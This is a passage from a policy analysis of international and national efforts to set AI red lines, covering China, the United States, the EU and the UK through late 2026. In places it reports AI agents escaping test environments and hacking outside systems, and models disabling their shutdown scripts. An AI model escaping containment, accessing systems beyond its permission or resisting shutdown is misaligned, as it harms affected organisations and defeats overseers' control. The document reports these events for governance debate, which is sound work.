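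Under the framework, officials and companies should grade a system's risks by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, then match their response to the grade. An appendix sets out the grading method. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) presented the closer link between grades and measures as one of the main changes from earlier versions. However, the governing principles do not name a level at which development or release must stop. A regulator could turn the grades into thresholds by attaching duties to them, but the framework cannot do so because it is not law.

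The committee also wants to "actively study" consensus guidelines for responding to catastrophic AI risks (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). Either an agreement on red lines or a list of good practices would fit that description. In the same sentence, the committee calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

### What Chinese developers actually have to obey

In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer described version 3.0 as guidance rather than mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, replied that it is still a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies. That gives it more weight than the word "guidance" might suggest, because the regulator that supervised the drafting also supervises the companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues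 that the CAC maintains its influence through the committee's annual updates.

China's firmest binding rules for AI deal with content. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid services from producing material that incites subversion, endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among other things. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, and some of the dangers in version 3.0 would first appear in such models. Lawmakers revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to address AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

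Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, come closer to the problem of control. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Forkast reports that developers must sort an agent's decisions into three categories: those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions. The first category is a small red line of sorts, because it bars the agent from making some decisions. However, it protects users of finished products and does not limit how capable the underlying model may become.

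A broader law may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said at a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into AI legislation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentioned draft AI laws by experts in its October headlines, but these drafts have no official force.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to strengthen global governance, respond to the needs of developing countries and narrow the digital divide (TechNode, 2025). China launched it in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although WAICO is not part of the UN system.

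China also says that the UN should be the "main channel" (主渠道) for governing AI. The two positions can coexist if WAICO's members use it to prepare common positions to take to the UN, which is roughly how Geopolitechs expected China to use it. Version 3.0 also presents WAICO as a platform for reaching "a global governance framework with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识的全球治理框架) as soon as possible. If China ever proposed its own red lines, WAICO would be an obvious place to start, but limits agreed there would not bind American developers unless the United States joined or accepted them elsewhere.

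Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She thinks China is offering these countries more than it did in its earlier attempts to found technology bodies, which had little success, but she wants to see a broader range of members before calling WAICO a success.

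### China's statements at the UN in 2026

When the Security Council first debated AI, in 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". Its ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke about AI at a Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's long account of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), contains neither "red line" nor "bottom line".

Fu's most specific demands concerned military AI. He said countries should avoid an arms race and ensure that "humans always hold the final decision" (人类始终掌握最终决策权). He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, a prohibition already contained in the laws of war. For civilian AI, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for a crackdown on misuse by terrorists and organised crime.

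He spent much of the speech on access. He said every country should be free to choose its AI products, and that exclusive "small circles" (小圈子) that force countries to take sides endanger global security. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. On 24 November he told the Council that states should not stretch the concept of national security too far or use a technological advantage to violate other countries' sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

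On 15 September, a week before the September meeting, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was committed to holding the "bottom line of security" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). In that statement, this meant improving laws, policies and ethical rules so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable", which a state could do without giving up any capability.

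### What China has not signed

China did not join the Seoul Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May 2024, so it never joined the plan to develop shared thresholds. It has not endorsed the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. In September 2024 it also declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI in Seoul, although it had supported the call to action from the first such summit, in The Hague. It is not a party to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it did not help negotiate.

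Unlike the convention, the four political texts would not have bound China legally. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris summit statement and the New Delhi declaration, which are broader and contain no thresholds. It may be avoiding specific limits, or it may be avoiding texts drafted mainly by the United States and its allies. The military blueprint offers some support for the second explanation. Dozens of states endorsed the blueprint, which asked them to keep human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control the decision to use such weapons.

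### Is China open to international red lines?

The nuclear agreement is the best evidence that it might be. China also proposed its own ban in a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. It wanted states to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by five features that include the absence of human control throughout a mission and having no way to stop the weapon once it is active. This is a red line in the full sense, but the definition is so narrow that hardly any military would want a weapon that met it, and China would give up little by accepting the ban.

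The evidence on frontier models mostly shows official concern. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that he also referred to "loss of control" (失控), his first known use of the term specifically for AI. She doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before his speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal seemed to interpret human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

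Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks China's stance has really changed. She writes in the same forum that when Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, she argues, officials have more reason to show that they share the worries of people such as the signatories of the Global Call. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". An interview in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described an earlier stage, in which Beijing had raised AI safety for discussion but had not yet decided its position.

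Some official and semi-official voices are less enthusiastic. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

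The rival reading is that China uses the language of safety to serve control at home and influence abroad. The binding rules fit this reading well because they deal with the content models may produce before they deal with models' capabilities. An entry in version 3.0 also fits. It lists other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, which lets China call for an end to American controls on safety grounds. China also openly courts developing countries in its diplomacy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported that China's 2024 plan for AI capacity building centred on them. China's General Assembly resolution that year had the same theme. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina observes that Washington is not the intended audience for much of this.

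This reading explains the speeches better than it explains the technical documents. A government that only wanted to please Indonesia or Ethiopia would not need to describe how models disable their shutdown scripts. Version 3.0 also warns that users can remove the safeguards of open-source models and that developers cannot recall every copy to repair it. Both warnings apply directly to the models Chinese companies give away.

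Both readings can be true, since a party that values order has its own reasons to fear machines it cannot control. Deciding who would set and check the limits is a harder problem for an international agreement. China opposes outside interference in its internal affairs and, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Its standards do let developers hire outside assessors, and they envisage outside researchers testing open models. The evidence that China is interested in a shared rule about human control is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it would consent to foreign inspection.

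## The United States: rejection of global governance and reliance on company pledges

American officials have rejected international control of AI more bluntly than Chinese officials have. Under President Joe Biden, the United States signed the early summit texts and agreed to help develop shared thresholds, but it never sought an international ban on any frontier capability. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials have repeatedly told other governments that the United States will not accept global governance of AI. In September 2026, after American models hacked outside systems, six companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves.

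### Voluntary commitments under Biden

In July 2023, seven developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, pledged to the Biden White House that their own staff and outside experts would test their models before release. Eight more companies joined in September. In October, Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The order gave the government no power to block a model.

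The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, led the drafting of the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention in September 2024, after pressing for each country to decide how to apply the treaty to private companies. Biden left office without ratifying it.

Biden drew some red lines for his own government. An October 2024 framework on national security uses of AI barred agencies from taking humans out of decisions "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". A month later, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control such decisions. For frontier models, however, the administration asked other countries only for cooperation on testing and thresholds.

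### The refusal to sign in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's AI reporting order on his first day in office. Three days later, he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*.

Vice President JD Vance took this policy to the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not dismiss all safety concerns, however, and he called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

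The United States then declined to sign the summit statement and gave no detailed public explanation. The statement contained no red lines, so they cannot have been the reason. It called for inclusive and sustainable AI and for more coordination in international governance, and both goals clashed with the new administration's politics. Vance had also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments on AI, and China signed the statement.

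### What officials have told other governments since

The administration set out its objections more fully in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that have proposed rules for AI, and says that "too many of these efforts have advocated for burdensome regulations". It also criticizes vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' influence on technical standards. It calls for American diplomats to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation", but not to withdraw from international discussions.

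On the same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which sets the goal that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". So the administration wants some AI rules to spread across borders, provided they are American and other countries adopt them by choosing American products.

On 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI."

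Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports Kratsios's warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position had barely changed since 2025. His wording was slightly softer, because he accepted that governments would discuss AI at the UN, but he still ruled out the outcome that the signatories of the Global Call want from those talks.

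### The cooperation Washington accepts

Trump himself made a proposal that fits poorly with these speeches. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios first addressed the Council, he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

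The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans a class of weapons but provides no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Trump did not explain how AI would verify compliance, and his proposal would have used AI to enforce an existing red line rather than set a new one for AI. Even so, an American president had publicly endorsed international verification of a ban, which is usually the hardest part of an arms control agreement to accept.

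In August 2025, the administration let the UN General Assembly create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI without calling a vote. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, although the panel can only give advice. The United States also now opposes an annual resolution on autonomous weapons that it supported under Biden.

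| Text or decision | What it does | US position |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Encourages safe and trustworthy AI | Led the drafting |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Plans proposals on shared thresholds | Joined |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Binds parties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Sets broad priorities | Refused |
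| General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Creates a scientific panel and a dialogue | Did not call a vote |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorses voluntary measures | Joined |
| Appointment of the scientific panel, February 2026 | Names its 40 members | Voted against |

Esther Brimmer, a former State Department official, thinks President Trump "prefers one-on-one diplomacy" but is not about to leave the UN. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important*, she notes that his September 2026 speech attacked the "far-left agenda of globalist bureaucrats" without threatening to withdraw. Shortly before the speech, the United States paid $725 million in overdue dues, which protected its vote in the General Assembly. Also in September, it agreed with China to set up an incident channel.

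This record suggests that the administration is willing to negotiate with another government about a specific danger and to sign a declaration that places no obligations on companies. It resists permanent international bodies, even those with no binding authority.

### An order to call AI "super intelligence"

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI should be renamed because "artificial" made it sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". On 29 September, he signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

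Federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It also gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in current law.

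Until Congress acts, the order defines "super intelligence" as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'". It sets no capability threshold and imposes no duty on developers.

The new name creates a problem for anyone trying to write a red line. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for an AI system that far surpasses humans at almost everything, which may not exist yet. Campaigners called for a ban on developing it in October 2025, and OpenAI's founders proposed limiting how capable it becomes in November 2026. American federal usage now applies the term to AI in general, so a ban on super intelligence would cover even spam filters. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) objects that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark "a line" beyond which more capable systems need closer checks.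 In *AISN #83*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) covered the company accord signed on the same day and explained to readers that the term "refers broadly to AI".

Negotiators could avoid this by describing the capability they want to limit without using the term, as the Beijing scientists did. But the confusion may spread, because the US government has been pressing its partners to adopt the term. On 17 October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", apparently to avoid both names.

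### The White House accord

Before September, the administration had taken one modest step towards overseeing frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing American leadership partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

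On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both Biden's commitments and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

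As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
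2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord comes closest to a red line in its passage on hacking, which concerns how a model behaves and overlaps with the Beijing scientists' line against autonomous cyberattacks. But the passage covers only access that the developer did not intend. The accord's four layers include no capability threshold and no point at which a company must stop. All six companies had already promised more in the Seoul commitments, where they agreed to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model at all. The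 accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on the role of the board and on audits, which the earlier text left largely to each company.

Outsiders will check the companies but report to the companies' own boards. Trump told reporters he did not want the government to check them because "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can act against companies for misleading the public about what they do.

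The six companies set firm dates more than two months later. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, the same date as the Global Call's deadline for an international agreement. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone publishes their findings.

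*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". It also cites two news reports from the day the accord came out that cast doubt on self-policing. The New York Times reported, during OpenAI's annual developer conference, that the company's leaders had disregarded employees' concerns about security well before the Hugging Face hack. Reuters described a leaked Anthropic prospectus that warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

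Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and credited the president's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

### Competition with China

American officials most often justify their position by citing the race with China. Vance argued in a New York Times interview in May 2025 that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. The fear is reasonable, but it is a reason to oppose only limits that bind the United States alone. An agreement that also bound China, and that each side could verify, would address it, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for coordination for much the same reason. To reject such an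 agreement, the administration would need another argument, for example that China would cheat and inspectors would miss it.

The Trump administration has not always put the AI race with China first. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved customers in China its H200 chips, which are far more powerful than those it could previously export there.

### Distrust of the UN

A second reason is the administration's narrow view of the UN's role. Brimmer writes that the administration regards peace and security as the UN's main, and preferably only, business, and sees some value in the Security Council. The administration has pulled out of the World Health Organization and the Human Rights Council. An AI agency with inspectors would be the kind of body it dislikes most, especially if China helped to run it.

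The US objection to global governance does not rule out a treaty between a few governments, which could verify each other's compliance without the UN. American allies have not waited for the US to propose one. According to Bello, the leaders' call had signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission by late October, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. They want an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello would like Canada and the EU to go further and jointly demand more information about the models that companies keep for internal use, most of which are American.

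### Fear of capture by incumbents

Officials also suspect large developers of seeking regulation to keep out smaller rivals, a practice economists call regulatory capture. In Paris, Vance advised leaders that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, they should consider whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from California's law.

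Regulatory capture is a danger, but the accord does little to prevent it. Six of the richest companies in the industry will now meet regularly to write safety standards. No start-ups signed the accord, whereas a public regulator would at least have to consult them.

### The dispute with Congress and the states

Trump also opposes AI regulation by American states. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements a December 2025 order to protect AI companies from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" under differing state laws. That order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

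Trump acted by executive order because Congress had refused to legislate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Members of both parties have since proposed federal regulators with the power to block dangerous models, but the Republican leadership has shown little urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson said after the September meeting that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive".

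Courts may fill some of the gap left by voluntary pledges. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability," regulation and an end to the race between developers. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that OpenAI is not excused because its models acted autonomously. If they win, a developer could owe damages for what its models do on their own, even if it kept its promises to the White House.

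## The European Union and the United Kingdom after Bletchley

The European Union and the United Kingdom have been more willing than the United States to discuss international rules for AI, but their domestic approaches differ. The EU bans ten uses of AI by law, and the last two bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The UK has no law on frontier models and relies on a government institute that tests them with the developers' consent. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI. He hopes for an agreement in November 2027.

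### What the Bletchley Declaration said and left out

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", whether because people misuse a model or because it fails to do what humans intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Beijing scientists described much the same dangers four months later.

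The Bletchley Declaration prescribed very little. Its signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". On frontier risks, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". It said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration contains no prohibitions or thresholds, provides no way to check what anyone does, and does not mention military AI or red lines.

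This vagueness probably helped to bring in both Washington and Beijing. When governments at Seoul turned to thresholds six months later, China stayed out.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when its leaders went to Bletchley. Article 5 of the act lists prohibited practices. It took effect on 2 February 2025, ahead of most of the other rules, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* explains. The original eight bans cover, in outline:

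- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
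- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack

These bans also apply to companies based outside the EU. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the act to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" inside the EU. According to Cooley, the act also covers companies whose systems produce outputs that people use in the EU. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for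 makers of general-purpose models who fail to meet their obligations.

Article 5 therefore has most of the features campaigners want in a red line. A legislature set the limits, public authorities check compliance, and breaches can bring very large fines. But the eight bans cover what people do to other people with AI, and none matches a danger on the Beijing scientists' list. The closest is the ban on manipulation, which protects the public, whereas the scientists were worried about systems that mislead their own designers and regulators. A model that can copy itself or plan a cyberattack falls under the act's risk-management duties, which most large developers meet through the voluntary Code of Practice.

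The act also excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators had little choice, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. This exclusion covers two of the best-known candidates for an international red line, autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear launches. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a system reaches the market.

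### The bans added in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to simplify it. Legislators adopted the omnibus on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The omnibus gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises as bans on sexual deepfakes and on child sexual abuse material. Public anger had grown in January, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok posted large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

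The new bans are structured differently from the older ones. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they cover both systems designed to produce such material and systems where these outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" because reasonable and effective safeguards are missing. An ordinary image generator can therefore stay on the market if its safeguards work. The Seoul commitments similarly allow a dangerous capability if it is adequately guarded, but under the AI Act, regulators and courts ultimately decide whether the safeguards are good enough, not the developer. Legislators could apply the same rule to a model that helps people make biological weapons, though the omnibus did not do so.

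Even these bans had opponents. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate laws, Ireland supported a new prohibition. Finland objected that adding banned practices would make the rules less predictable and delay the rest of the package. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the list in Article 5 every year, but extending it requires a new law. An international list would be even harder to extend, because any one government could refuse.

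### Has the EU tried to make its bans global?

The EU has promoted global standards, a treaty and its own approach to regulation, but in its main texts on the subject it does not ask other countries to adopt Article 5. In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "minimum global standards" for safe and ethical AI and for a scientific panel like the one on climate change. A month later the EU and the rest of the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers. Under the code, systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights are unacceptable, but the code is voluntary and companies decide which systems those are.

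The European Parliament went furthest when it urged the EU and its member states in 2018 to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the AI Act does not cover. Parliament cannot conduct such negotiations itself, and the member states have never agreed on whether to support a ban.

When the first governments signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, von der Leyen posted that "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*. That was an exaggeration, because the treaty contains none of the act's bans.

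The EU's bans spread mainly when companies choose to follow them everywhere. But a company can also switch off a prohibited feature only in Europe, and a government that wants to score its citizens does not need access to European customers. In September 2026 the Commission joined the leaders' call on frontier AI, which was about testing models.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention is the first AI treaty written to be legally binding, and the Council of Europe (2024) also opened it for signature to non-members. The duty to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law applies directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. Parties must also assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and have independent domestic oversight.

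For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* differ on this choice. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so ratifying the treaty probably changed little for companies that already had to comply with the act.

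The convention addresses prohibitions in a single paragraph of Article 16. Each party must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It need not adopt a ban, so two parties could examine the same facial recognition system, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. The paragraph also gives governments no way to hold one another to any red lines they draw at home.

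The exemptions are wide:

- National defence is entirely outside the treaty.
- Parties need not apply it when they protect national security, as long as they respect international law and their own democratic institutions.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The last exemption could cover much of a frontier laboratory's work before a release, including the use of AI to build successor systems. The treaty also has no inspectors or fines. Parties report to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations.

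By 23 October 2026 twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Five of the states are outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so at least three members still have to ratify. The treaty, the first binding one on AI, is not yet in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

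### From hosting the summit to refusing to sign

The week before the UK hosted the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the country would not "rush to regulate". His government focused on testing and told Parliament that it had launched "the world's first AI Safety Institute". The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities but depends on developers for access.

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, but announced no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding the following year, but he did not introduce a bill to do so. The Guardian reported in February 2025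 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration, and by June Kyle was planning a broader bill for a later parliamentary session.

On 11 February 2025 the UK and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit statement. A UK government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office denied following Washington's lead, and the British complaints differed from the American ones, since JD Vance had warned in Paris of too much regulation. The British complaints also fit the facts, because the statement left out the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. But the British explanation did not mention thresholds, and the UK did not publish a stronger text of its own.

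Three days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Some critics took the new name as a sign that Britain was giving up on AI safety. The change mattered less than it seemed for the dangers in the red-lines debate, because the institute kept testing AI models for the risks of weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control.

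### Pressure from Parliament

In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In a debate that month, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that regulators can audit a service that humans provide, but lack ways to enforce the same rules when an AI tool provides it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the House of Lords in June 2026, one speaker thought the government was afraid of impeding growth and pointed out that it was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

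The hacking incidents of summer 2026 made the subject more urgent. On 14 September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), one of the committee's 20 recommendations was to ban emotion inference. These proposals would bring the UK closer to Article 5. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose".

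Sobel also wanted a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, to support it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This was a rare case of a government answering a request for a specific red line.

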